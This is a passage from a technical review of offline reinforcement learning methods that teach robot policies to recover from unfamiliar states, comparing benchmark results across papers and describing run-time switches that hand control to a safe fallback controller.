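Density only measures how often the behaviour policy visited a state. Suppose 40% of the logged states are in a traffic jam, 4% on an open road and 0.01% on the verge. Their log densities are −0.9, −3.2 and −9.2, so the jam scores higher than the open road. DASP reduces this problem by clipping the score at a threshold, because states need only enough density, not the most possible. With a threshold of 1%, the jam and the road both score −4.6, and only the verge scores lower. The choice between jam and road then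 depends on the Q-function.

DASP uses one generative model both to predict the next state and to estimate density. One encoder compresses a state and action into a short code, a second encoder compresses the next state, and training makes the two codes agree. A decoder turns the code into a next state. To score an action, DASP predicts the next state and computes the model's training loss on that predicted transition. It treats a low loss as a sign of high density.

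The proceedings version has the policy maximise the clipped loss, which would send it towards unfamiliar states. But Jiang and colleagues say there that a higher score means higher density, so the score is presumably the negative of the loss. Even with the sign reversed, part of the loss can provide little information about familiarity, because it measures how well the decoder reproduces a next state that came from the same decoder. Most of that information has to come from the comparison of codes.

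The objection to SCAS in the DASP paper also applies to DASP, which must predict the next state before scoring it. However, DASP averages over sampled predictions, so it depends less on any single one.

### Climbing the density while the agent runs

SDC, SCAS, ODAF and DASP all teach recovery during training, close to logged states. *Back to the Manifold* (Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2022) instead computes a recovery action while the robot is running. The robot arm learns by imitation, copying expert demonstrations from camera images, with no rewards.

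An image cannot be moved "towards the data" directly, so they first train an encoder $E$ that converts images into positions, with the rule

$$E(s')=E(s)+a.$$

If the arm moves 2 centimetres to the left, its encoded position moves by the same amount, so the robot can carry out any direction in the encoded space as an action. The encoder needs its own data, in which the arm moves evenly through the whole workspace. Reichlin and colleagues recorded six such trajectories with 1,741 steps in total, which can be used for several tasks as long as the scene stays the same.

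A second network estimates the density $\rho$ of the demonstrated positions. Its inputs are the image from the start of the task, which shows where the object lies, and whether the gripper is holding the object. It does not receive the current image, because that image shows the arm and the network could assign a high density to wherever the arm is.

The recovery action climbs this density, and the robot blends it with the cloned policy:

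$$\pi_R(s)=\eta\,\nabla\rho(E(s)),\qquad\tilde\pi(s)=\bar\rho\,\pi(s)+(1-\bar\rho)\,\pi_R(s).$$

The weight $\bar\rho=1/(1+e^{-(\rho+\varepsilon)/\tau})$ is near 1 in familiar positions and should be near 0 elsewhere. But if $\rho$ is an ordinary density, it cannot be negative, so with the published settings, $\varepsilon=2$ and $\tau=0.5$, $\bar\rho$ is always at least 0.98 and the recovery action never gets more than 2% of the weight. The settings make sense if $\rho$ stands for the log density, because $\bar\rho$ is then 0.5 at a log density of −2 and 0.02 at −4.

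The choice also determines how strongly the robot is pulled back. The gradients below are for demonstrations spread around a single point with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Distance from the centre | Gradient of the density | Gradient of the log density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −24 | −10 |
| 0.3 | −1.3 | −30 |
| 0.5 | −0.0007 | −50 |

With the ordinary density, the pull almost disappears where the robot needs it most. With the log density, it grows with distance.

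In either case, the robot moves towards states that are more common in the data without checking for obstacles on the way. It also doesn't distinguish good states from bad ones. This is reasonable when every demonstration comes from an expert, but with a log of mixed quality, the robot would move towards the most common states even if they were bad.

### What each method learns and constrains

In the table, "both" means that a method restricts actions and their results. The last column concerns the choice of familiar states. Every method except density ascent also maximises a Q-function separately.

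| Method | What it learns for recovery or constraint | What it constrains | Does value affect which familiar states it favours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDC | Forward model, transition model | Both: outcomes through MMD, actions through CQL | No |
| SCAS | Forward model, state values | Outcomes, and through them most unlogged actions | Yes, by $e^{\alpha V}$ |
| StaCQ | Forward and inverse models, reward model if needed, values of state pairs | Outcomes | Yes, it picks the best reachable state |
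| ODAF | Forward model, ensemble of Q-networks | Both: outcomes through the penalty, actions through the lowest Q-value | No |
| DASP | One model for next states and their density | Outcomes | No |
| Density ascent | Position encoder, density model, cloned policy | Both: actions near the data, outcomes away from it | No |

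## Do recovery methods work when they are tested?

In simulation, policies with recovery training usually lose less reward than ordinary offline policies when a disturbance knocks the robot off course. It is hard to say how much less, because scores for the same method differ widely between papers. Most of the tests also use short pushes, and a simulated robot that falls over starts again.

### The tasks and the push test

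D4RL's locomotion tasks use three simulated robots, Hopper, Halfcheetah and the two-legged Walker2d, which earn reward mainly by moving forward. Each robot has several datasets. The "random" data come from a random policy, the "medium" data from a partly trained one and the "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" contains the transitions collected while training the medium policy, and "medium-expert" is half medium and half expert data. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must get through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal.

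Ordinary D4RL scores measure recovery only indirectly, because the standard tests don't disturb the robot. When Jiang and colleagues tested OSR, they therefore made the robot take 5, 10 or 20 random actions, and the policy had to continue from wherever the robot ended up. They trained every policy on medium-expert data and averaged the normalised scores over four random seeds.

| Robot | Method | No push | 5 random steps | 20 random steps | Loss after 20 steps |
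|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | CQL | 62.4 | 56.2 | 42.1 | 32.5% |
| Halfcheetah | SDC | 101.3 | 100.9 | 83.3 | 17.8% |
| Halfcheetah | OSR | 94.7 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 3.2% |
| Halfcheetah | OSR-v | 99.1 | 98.4 | 79.8 | 19.5% |
| Walker2d | CQL | 98.7 | 81.1 | 52.0 | 47.3% |
| Walker2d | SDC | 105.3 | 102.7 | 95.6 | 9.2% |
| Walker2d | OSR | 114.3 | 113.3 | 110.1 | 3.7% |
| Walker2d | OSR-v | 112.9 | 110.3 | 106.7 | 5.5% |
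| Hopper | CQL | 111.0 | 110.4 | 54.4 | 51.0% |
| Hopper | SDC | 112.9 | 112.0 | 89.2 | 20.9% |
| Hopper | OSR | 113.1 | 111.4 | 106.1 | 6.2% |
| Hopper | OSR-v | 113.2 | 112.5 | 105.6 | 6.7% |

After 20 random steps, CQL had lost between a third and a half of its score, while OSR had lost at most 6.2%. With 5 or 10 steps, SDC and OSR both lost less than 4%, so OSR's advantage over SDC appears only after 20 steps. OSR-v did slightly worse than SDC on Halfcheetah.

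On Walker2d, CQL's score falls from 98.7 to 81.1 after 5 steps, a loss of 17.8%, but the paper prints 47.3%. That figure matches the loss after 20 steps, so it is presumably a copying error.

CQL is a weak baseline here because nothing in its training prepares it for disturbed states. In the supplement, Jiang and colleagues also compare OSR with RORL, an offline method that adds a smoothing term to make the agent more robust in unseen states. On Halfcheetah, RORL scored higher than OSR after 5 random steps (103.8 against 94.1) but much lower after 20 (55.6 against 91.7).

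### How hard was the push?

Jiang and colleagues describe the random actions as Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.001. These robots accept actions between −1 and 1, so adding noise of that size to the policy's actions would change almost nothing, and twenty such steps could hardly halve CQL's score.

The figure makes more sense if the noise replaced the policy's actions. The motors would then have been almost off for 20 steps, long enough that a walking robot could well lose its balance. Alternatively, the figure may be a mistake. The supplement describes the test without repeating the figure, and uses 0.001 instead for the noise added to logged states during training. For comparison, the push test for SCAS used noise with a magnitude of 0.5.

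The results still rank the methods under one shared disturbance. But another team could not repeat the test from the description, and the percentages don't show how strong a push OSR can withstand. Even the type of disturbance is uncertain, because the results overlap with the C-CQL paper's scores.

### Unfamiliar starts, false readings and long pushes

The supplement includes some more demanding experiments. In one, Jiang and colleagues start the robot in an unfamiliar state generated by a neural network rather than by simple random noise. They use a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. The first network is trained to produce states that look like logged ones but in which the behaviour policy's choice of action is as random as possible.

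| Robot | CQL score | CQL recovery rate | OSR score | OSR recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 20.4 | 33.8% | 40.1 | 69.9% |
| Hopper | 36.5 | 39.1% | 72.0 | 88.8% |
| Walker2d | 13.1 | 12.6% | 43.3 | 32.4% |

OSR recovered about twice as often as CQL, or slightly more, but it still failed from two in three of the Walker2d states. Jiang and colleagues do not say how they judged whether a robot had recovered. The result is still useful because OSR had trained only on Gaussian noise, and these states came from a different source.

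Other tests distort the agent's observations without changing the robot's actual state. Copying the logged action is the right response to a small false reading, so these tests should suit OSR. Jiang and colleagues compared OSR-10, a version with ten Q-networks, with RORL, training both with larger noise than usual. OSR-10 scored higher than RORL in seven of nine tests, but an attack that searches for the most damaging distortion still cut OSR-10's Hopper score from 103.5 to 49.4.

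Recovery can also fail when the agent is too far from the data. After 100 random steps, neither the OSR policy nor the inverse model could bring Walker2d back. Jiang and colleagues explain that the dataset contains no information about how to return from so far away, and they expect SDC to fail in the same way.

### Two papers, two rankings

When Mao and colleagues introduced SCAS, they reran OSR on all datasets using its official code, tuning the hyperparameters for each dataset as the OSR paper specifies. They also wrote their own version of SDC and tried five CQL settings on each dataset. Both papers cover twelve non-expert locomotion datasets, but their total scores rank the methods very differently.

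| Method | Total in the OSR paper | Total in the SCAS paper |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 628.4 | 708.9 |
| IQL | 718.8 | 718.8 |
| SDC | 725.9 | 714.6 |
| OSR | 830.1 | 606.7 |
| SCAS | – | 810.1 |

OSR scored lower in the rerun than in its own paper on all twelve datasets, and its total fell below that of CQL, the method it extends. On Hopper's medium-replay data, its score dropped from 96.7 to 42.1. Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain this gap. The rerun used five seeds with a spread of 12.3, and if that is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 57.

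SDC shows the opposite discrepancy on the same dataset, scoring 48.2 in the OSR paper and 94.8 in the rerun. This is easier to explain because CQL, on which SDC is built, rises similarly, from 48.6 to 88.7. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, SDC rises from 30.3 to 78.5 and CQL from 26.7 to 81.8. Jiang and colleagues took some of their comparison scores from earlier papers, so the older figures may reflect different CQL code or an older version of the data. SDC's total hardly changes because the rerun gave it lower scores elsewhere, such as 64.7 instead of 91.3 on Hopper's medium data.

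The fall in OSR's scores may be related to its narrow tolerance for training noise. The published noise setting for Hopper is 0.005, the highest value that Jiang and colleagues recommend, and training on one Hopper dataset collapsed at 0.01. A small difference in software or data preparation might therefore make some runs fail. The spread between seeds fits this explanation. In the rerun it was 16.4 points on Hopper's medium-expert data and 14.5 on Halfcheetah's, compared with less than 1 on both in the original paper.

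Both sets of scores come from teams promoting their own methods. Mao and colleagues did not rerun OSR's push test, so their results don't confirm or refute its small losses after a push. But they show that a user who follows the published instructions may end up with a much weaker policy.

The two papers used different versions of the AntMaze datasets, so OSR's average of 64.3 in its own paper (version 0) cannot be compared directly with its average of about 31 in the rerun (version 2). In the rerun, the total scores over six mazes were 185.2 for OSR, 218.0 for CQL, 289.2 for SDC, 392.4 for IQL and 410.8 for SCAS. IQL, which has no recovery training, clearly beat the two older recovery methods, OSR and SDC.

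### What happens without CQL

OSR and SDC both rely on CQL, and experiments by two teams show how much CQL matters. Jiang and colleagues trained OSR with and without CQL on the three medium-expert datasets, and compared OSR's inverse model with ordinary cloning. These are the average scores.

| Imitation term | Ordinary Q-learning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 90.7 |
| Cloning | 53.2 | 100.6 |
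| Inverse model | 60.5 | 107.4 |

The inverse model adds about 7 points to cloning in both columns, although the cloning here uses no noised states. CQL adds 47 points to both. A policy trained with the inverse model but without CQL scored well below one trained with CQL alone.

Mao and colleagues found that without CQL, the Q-values of both OSR and SDC diverged early in training, as those of ordinary off-policy learning did. SCAS's Q-values stayed close to the average return its policy earned over 1,000 episodes. This supports the argument that SCAS's recovery term also discourages actions missing from the dataset.

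Removing CQL also shortens training. On one dataset and one type of graphics card, training took 140 minutes with SCAS, 300 with OSR and 420 with SDC.

### How well SCAS recovers

In their own push test, Mao and colleagues added noise of magnitude 0.5 to the policy's actions for a varying number of steps. They compared SCAS with TD3+BC, CQL and SDC, but not OSR, over five seeds. SCAS scored highest at every level of disturbance, and its score fell less than the others' as the disturbance grew. The paper reports these results only as curves.

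A maze experiment tests recovery more directly. The robot is a point that moves around a rectangular map towards a goal. Mao and colleagues deleted every transition that touched one quarter of the map, then started the robot at random places inside that quarter. SCAS took 22.8 steps on average to leave it, and IQL took 37.7. SCAS scored 571.9 with a spread of 2.7 across seeds, and IQL scored 335.0 with a spread of 114.9.

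The missing quarter is much larger than the noise used to train SCAS, so the policy was not trained in most of it. It succeeded by generalising from the rest of the map. This is fairly easy when movement works the same way everywhere, but it would be harder if the missing quarter contained a wall that was not in the log. The comparison did not include SDC or OSR.

Mao and colleagues also tested different values of $\alpha$, the weight on high-value states, on four AntMaze tasks and on locomotion data. Good performance required a large $\alpha$, and the best value was generally 5. Results were worse at 10, probably because the training signal became noisier.

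These experiments involved no push, so they show that the value weighting produces a better policy under normal conditions, but not that it improves recovery. SCAS also still performed well on most tasks when Mao and colleagues removed the part of the objective that maximises $Q$. Its recovery term evidently teaches the policy to seek reward too, which probably explains some of SCAS's lead over SDC and OSR on D4RL.

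Varying the training noise gives a better idea of how much practice in disturbed states contributes. Without noise, SCAS can still learn to avoid leaving the data, but it gets no practice in returning. Its AntMaze results were worse without noise than with noise of 0.001 or 0.01. Noise of 1 made them much worse. But a little noise can also help a network generalise near the data, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of recovery.

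Adding the SCAS term also improved other methods. Across nine locomotion datasets, it raised CQL's total from 678.4 to 755.5, IQL's from 692.4 to 730.3 and TD3+BC's from 677.4 to 693.2. SCAS alone scored 764.9, higher than any of the combinations. Mao and colleagues suggest that combining two terms that discourage unlogged actions may make a policy too cautious.

On NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data from more conservative policies, SCAS scored a total of 548.7 across nine datasets. MOBILE, the best of the other methods, scored 546.5. SCAS used the same hyperparameters on every dataset, while MOBILE's were tuned for each one.

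### Later results

Newer methods have beaten these scores. In the 2026 paper that introduced DASP, Jiang and colleagues report that it averaged 89.0 over fifteen locomotion datasets, compared with 86.2 for OSR-10, 85.7 for RORL and 76.3 for SCAS. OSR averaged 76.7 in its own paper with its usual two Q-networks. Using ten therefore raised its score by 9.5 points, more than three times the gap between OSR-10 and DASP.

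DASP's AntMaze average of 68.6 is nearly the same as the 68.5 for SCAS. The table also lists 64.3 for OSR-10, but OSR-10's individual scores match those of plain OSR on the older datasets, so OSR-10 does not belong in the same ranking.

Jiang and colleagues also repeated OSR's push test, this time with policies trained on medium data. The table shows scores before and after 20 random steps, with losses calculated from those scores.

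| Method | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 66.8 to 35.4 (47%) | 104.8 to 82.1 (22%) | 102.4 to 71.8 (30%) |
| SDC | 47.1 to 34.0 (28%) | 91.3 to 75.5 (17%) | 81.1 to 65.3 (19%) |
| OSR-10 | 67.1 to 50.8 (24%) | 105.5 to 94.7 (10%) | 102.0 to 88.6 (13%) |
| DASP | 70.4 to 54.6 (22%) | 108.6 to 89.5 (18%) | 108.6 to 89.1 (18%) |

For DASP, the paper reports smaller losses of 20.5%, 15.8% and 14.4%. All nine reported losses, including those for 5 and 10 steps, would be correct if the undisturbed scores were about 68.7, 106.3 and 104.1. Jiang and colleagues may have calculated the losses from an earlier set of results.

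With the losses recalculated, DASP lost a larger share of its score than OSR-10 on Hopper and Walker2d, so steering towards dense data did not clearly improve recovery. After the push, DASP scored higher than OSR-10 on Halfcheetah and matched it on Walker2d, but DASP had scored higher on both before the push.

The test also shows how much the result depends on the training data. OSR lost 3.2% on Halfcheetah after training on medium-expert data, while OSR-10 lost 24% here after training on medium data, even though its extra Q-networks should, if anything, have helped.

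Jiang and colleagues tested whether DASP's density score can recognise unfamiliar outcomes by comparing the actions of a well-trained policy with random actions. On Halfcheetah, the average score was 0.64 for the trained policy and 0.38 for random actions. With the simulator's true next states in place of DASP's predictions, the scores were 0.61 and 0.37, so the predictions were good enough for this purpose. Random actions are easy to recognise, so a harder test would use sensible-looking actions that lead just outside the data.

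Hepburn and colleagues report that, without disturbances, StaCQ beat all the model-free methods they compared it with on D4RL's locomotion tasks and did well in AntMaze. This supports their case for allowing unlogged actions that lead to logged states, but it provides little evidence about recovery.

### What the tests leave out

D4RL scores measure only reward. A robot that regains its balance with a movement violent enough to break a joint scores the same as one that regains it gently. In Hopper and Walker2d, a fall ends the episode and the robot earns no further reward, but it starts the next episode undamaged. For a patient or a real vehicle, one failed recovery could matter more than a higher average over many successful ones.

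The averages also don't show how often recovery fails. CQL's score of 54.4 on Hopper after 20 random steps could mean that the robot always moved at half speed, or that it fell early in half the episodes and ran normally in the rest. These two cases need different safeguards. Only the experiment with generated states includes a recovery rate, and only the maze experiment measures how long recovery takes.

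Random pushes are also milder than many real disturbances because they partly cancel out. Twenty independent pushes of equal size add up to a typical displacement of about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ pushes, but twenty in the same direction add up to 20. The push tests also stop the disturbance after a few steps and leave the robot unchanged, whereas a steady wind, a heavier load or a worn motor would keep acting after the policy began to recover. The load and the motor would also change the dynamics, so a model trained on the log would predict the wrong next state.

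Four or five seeds are too few to show whether a small difference between methods is real, particularly when some training runs fail completely. On Halfcheetah, DASP scored 54.6 after 20 random steps, with a spread of 4.2, and OSR-10 scored 50.8, with no spread given. DASP's lead of 3.8 points is smaller than the spread between its runs.

All of these experiments took place in simulators, except that Reichlin and colleagues tried density ascent on a real robot arm. The arm learned without rewards, so its results cannot be compared with D4RL scores.

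## When should a running agent hand control to a fallback?

OSR, SCAS and related methods train the policy to recover, but they don't check its actions once the agent is running. A run-time switch checks each action the policy proposes and sometimes executes another controller's action instead.

A switch has four parts. A score $u(s,a)$ rates how doubtful the proposed action is, and a threshold $\tau$ sets the score at which the switch intervenes. The fallback supplies the replacement action, and a return rule determines when the learned policy gets control back. In the simplest version, the agent executes

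$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_{\text{learned}}&\text{if }u(s_t,a_{\text{learned}})<\tau,\\a_{\text{fallback}}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The test runs at every step, so control returns as soon as the learned policy proposes an acceptable action.

Many current designs descend from Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021). *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes it as combining a task policy that pursues reward with a recovery policy that avoids constraint violations. A safety critic, first trained on offline examples of violations, estimates the discounted probability that the proposed action will lead to one. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts. Control engineers had already used a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in which a certified backup takes over from an unverified controller.

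### How many alarms are justified?

Suppose an agent runs for 1,000 steps and its choices are unreliable on 10 of them. Suppose also that a detector misses 10% of the unreliable steps and raises false alarms on 5% of the other 990.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable steps | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Reliable steps | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 58.5 | 941.5 | 1,000 |

The switch hands over control about 58 times, but only about 15% of these handovers are justified, and it still misses one unreliable step. Most handovers are false alarms because reliable steps are 99 times as common as unreliable ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would reduce the handovers to about 19, nearly half of them justified. But if a designer does this by raising the threshold, the switch will also miss more unreliable steps.

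The harm from the false alarms depends on the fallback. If it is an older controller that does the job adequately, 49 unnecessary handovers do little harm, but if it is an emergency stop, the agent will hardly get anything done.

Missing one of the ten unreliable steps may only delay the alarm by a step if all ten belong to one excursion from the data, but it may cause an accident if each step is a separate hazard.

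### What the score can measure

ODAF penalises disagreement within an ensemble of networks during training, and a running agent can use the same signal to decide when to switch to the fallback. Monte Carlo dropout needs less compute than an ensemble because it runs one network several times with random parts disabled.

The spread of predictions can reflect both a lack of data and randomness in the environment, but only a lack of data is a reason to distrust the policy. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, separates the two in a controller for electricity networks. Each of the controller's critics predicts a distribution of returns. Zhang measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, as the average squared distance of these distributions from their common centre, and randomness as the variance within each distribution.

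Suppose two critics each predict a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The variance of each prediction is 25, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0 because the critics predict the same distribution. If one critic predicts exactly 2 and the other exactly 8, the variance of each prediction is 0 and the epistemic uncertainty is 9. As with ODAF, the score fails if the networks agree by chance on an unseen state.

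The agent can hand over control when the current state is far from its nearest neighbour in the log, or when the data around it are sparse. This works well when the state consists of a few measurements but poorly when it consists of many. Two random points in a unit square are 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a 1,000-dimensional cube, the average is about 12.9 but the standard deviation is only 0.24, so almost all pairs are about equally far apart. Zhang gives this as a reason to avoid such detectors for electricity networks, where one of the test cases has 907 connection points. Compressing the measurements first can help, because real data fill much less of the space than random points do.

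**Predicted risk.** A safety critic like Recovery RL's estimates whether an action is dangerous, not whether it is unfamiliar. The two differ because a new route may be harmless and a familiar one may regularly end in a crash. But the critic needs examples of failure, and a careful operator's log may contain none. It also extrapolates outside the data, so it can underestimate a dangerous action's risk, just as a Q-network can overestimate the action's return.

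### Setting the threshold on held-out data

A detector score of 0.4 means little until the designer has seen how the detector scores data held out of its training. The kind of held-out data available determines which error the designer can control.

If the held-out data contain only normal operation, the designer can limit false alarms. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this with conformal prediction, which sets the threshold by ranking the held-out scores. For example, with 99 held-out scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new score from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of falling at or below the threshold.

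This guarantee requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive steps of one trajectory are not exchangeable, so Seo and colleagues give each trajectory a single score, a high quantile of the uncertainties along it. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random numbers, so it does not indicate how many unfamiliar situations the detector will catch.

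If the designer has examples of bad decisions, the threshold can limit misses instead. Zhang collects held-out states where the learned policy earns much less reward, or incurs much more constraint cost, than a reference policy assumed to be optimal. Zhang then sets the threshold at a low quantile of the uncertainty scores at those states. With 200 such states and a tolerated miss rate of 5%, the switch would catch about 190 of them. The rule does not limit false alarms, and such a reference policy is much easier to obtain in a simulator than on a live network.

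A designer who has both kinds of example can balance the two errors, but small samples leave the result uncertain. If a threshold misses 5 of 50 known failures, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. Even a large calibration set supports the threshold only when the agent runs under conditions similar to those in which the set was collected.

### Separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty

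A robot arm learning to insert a USB plug can damage the plug or the motherboard. To guard against this during online training, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) hands control to a recovery policy when either the predicted risk or the uncertainty of that prediction exceeds its threshold.

The risk estimate obeys the recursion

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=c+(1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

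where $c$ is 1 if a violation occurs and 0 otherwise. If a violation is certain $k$ steps from now, the exact risk is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.9$, for illustration, that is 0.66 four steps ahead and 0.59 five steps ahead. SEVI's risk threshold of 0.65 for the USB task would therefore give four steps' warning. An action with only a 50% chance of ever causing a violation could never exceed 0.5, so an exact risk estimate would not trigger the switch at all.

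For uncertainty, SEVI uses evidential learning, in which one network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible predictions. The uncertainty is

$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\nu$ represents the amount of evidence for the prediction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe its noise. With $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=1$, the uncertainty is 0.5 at $\nu=1$ and 0.05 at $\nu=10$. The USB threshold is 0.45, so the first value triggers recovery even if the predicted risk is low.

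Training penalises high evidence when a prediction is wrong, but only on recorded data, so the network has to generalise to output low evidence in a new situation. Shithil and Liu tested this partly by training on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 trajectories from one failure region. Uncertainty fell as the data grew. This shows that the uncertainty score responds to coverage within a known region, but it is a weaker test of how the score behaves in entirely new situations.

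Shithil and Liu train the recovery policy offline on demonstrations in which people steered the robot back from near-failures, with 200 demonstrations for the USB task. They use TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the demonstrated corrections, and set the reward to the negative of the predicted risk.

They set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts, then tested the detector with distracting objects and altered cable layouts around the USB slot.

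| Detector | Unsafe trajectories caught | Safe trajectories passed | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk critic alone | 51% | 65% | 2.4 ms |
| Dropout | 40% | 77% | 4.2 ms |
| Ensemble | 43% | 85% | 8.2 ms |
| SEVI | 57% | 91% | 2.6 ms |

SEVI was the best detector but still missed 43% of unsafe trajectories, compared with 18% under familiar conditions. Its speed advantage over the ensemble matters little because the USB robot chooses an action only every 100 milliseconds.

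The next table shows the average number of unsafe events during training, with the final success rate in brackets. Block plucking and nut transport are simulated, and the USB figures come from a real robot arm, with three sessions of three hours each per method.

| What triggers recovery | Block plucking | Nut transport | USB insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 270 (67%) | 450 (52%) | 56 (71%) |
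| Ordinary risk critic | 220 (75%) | 358 (61%) | 35 (68%) |
| SEVI, risk only | 234 (77%) | 360 (63%) | 32 (66%) |
| SEVI, risk or uncertainty | 154 (81%) | 310 (67%) | 15 (83%) |

The last three rows use the same recovery policy, so the differences between them come from the switching rule. Adding the uncertainty threshold to the risk threshold reduced unsafe events on every task, by 23.5% overall. Uncertainty alone was a worse trigger than risk alone. The combined rule had 31.1% fewer unsafe events than an uncertainty-only version, which implies that the uncertainty-only version had about 695 across the three tasks, compared with 626 for the risk-only version.

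Shithil and Liu also moved both thresholds up and down by 20%, which changed success rates by less than 9% on every task. Measuring unsafe events would test the thresholds better, since a robot can make several dangerous contacts and still finish a task.

### Predicting failures with a world model

A switch can also predict failures by simulating the next few steps. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, use this approach, which they call FARL, while fine-tuning a robot policy that first learned offline. A world model, which is a learned simulator, compresses the state into a code $z$ and predicts what will happen if the task policy continues for $H$ steps. The score is the discounted sum of predicted violations,

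$$C_H=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,C_\theta(z_i,a_i)\Big],$$

where $C_\theta$ is the model's prediction of a violation at each step. If $C_H$ exceeds a chosen limit, a recovery policy supplies the action. Only the task policy continues to learn during fine-tuning.

The world model needs recorded failures. In simulation, Li and colleagues produced them by adding noise to the offline policy and recording 20,000 to 200,000 transitions per task. On the real arm, a person steered the robot into failures. Collecting all the task, recovery and failure demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

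Over a million steps of fine-tuning on each of four simulated tasks, FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes on average than fine-tuning without a safeguard. Li and colleagues then replaced one part of the system at a time. The table gives the number of failed episodes for each version.

| Task | FARL | Safety critic from Recovery RL | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
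| Kick a ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object past a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

The world model and the recovery policy helped most with the rolling ball. On the vase task, FARL's spread was 711 episodes, larger than its lead over either alternative. Even with the reduction, a robot that fails more than 3,000 times while learning would be impractical outside a simulator.

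On a real robot arm, failures fell by an average of 73.1% across three tasks with 50 training episodes each. FARL's final return was about 25% higher than the unprotected method's on one task and within 4% of it on the other two. However, FARL's policies started with higher returns, and on two tasks they gained less from fine-tuning.

FARL does not check whether the world model is reliable in the current situation. Seo and colleagues show the risk with a simulated car whose training data contain no examples of entering one of two danger zones. When the world model predicts a drive into that zone, the car reappears in a safe place in the prediction. A detector that examines only the predicted state finds nothing unusual, because the model has replaced an unfamiliar outcome with a familiar one.

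Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the transition, using an ensemble that predicts the next code from the current code and action. They combine this uncertainty $u$ with a safety margin $\ell(z)$ that is negative for known failures:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the conformal threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. A transition with uncertainty above $\epsilon$ thus counts as a failure, even if the predicted state looks safe.

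The latent safety filter then looks further ahead with

$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde\ell_t+\gamma\min\big\{\tilde\ell_t,\;\max_a V(z_{t+1})\big\}.$$

Apart from the effect of discounting, $V$ is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The filter accepts the proposed action if $V$ at the predicted next state exceeds a small positive threshold. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action with the highest predicted $V$. The robot can therefore turn away before reaching the unfamiliar region. Seo and colleagues report that the filter detected risks early and proposed reliable backup actions in simulation and hardware tests on three camera-based tasks, including one in which a person played Jenga through a robot arm.

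### Certifying actions from a fixed log

SEVI and FARL protect robots that continue to learn online. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) introduces MoViL, which instead learns its policy, safety check and fallback from a fixed log. The log must record a safety cost for each transition.

1. Start with all logged states that violate no constraint.
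2. Keep a state if at least 10% of the behaviour policy's actions there are estimated to avoid a violation and lead to another kept state.
3. Repeat this test with the smaller set. After $k$ rounds, the remaining states should allow at least $k$ more safe steps. A state also stays in the set if the log contains $k$ safe steps after it.
4. Train two networks to predict whether a given action keeps the agent inside the final set, and use the lower prediction as the action's score.

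The agent normally follows a policy cloned from the highest-return fifth of the low-cost trajectories. If the cloned action scores below 0.99, the fallback compares it with nine random variations on it and picks whichever of the ten has the lowest predicted cost. Because the variations lie near the cloned action, the agent usually stays close to logged behaviour.

Even with a threshold of 0.99, the chance of staying inside the set for 100 steps would be only $0.99^{100}\approx37\%$ if every action barely passed and the scores were accurate. The fallback action doesn't have to pass the test, so if all ten candidates are dangerous, the agent still executes one of them.

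Wang and Zhang prove that the procedure keeps well-supported safe states and excludes states from which failure is unavoidable. The proof requires deterministic transitions, a behaviour policy that chooses safe continuations often enough, and small network errors. They compared the learned safe set with a numerical solution for a simulated car that drives at constant speed around an obstacle. The two sets overlapped by 99.3%, and MoViL wrongly accepted 0.4% of the unsafe states.

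MoViL kept the average cost within the limit on all 17 benchmark tasks. The table gives average scores, and the limit is a normalised cost of 1. CDT is a sequence model conditioned on target reward and cost. LSPC and GSCO are generative methods that restrict the policy to safer or more familiar actions.

| Method | Robot reward | Robot cost | Driving reward | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 |
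| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

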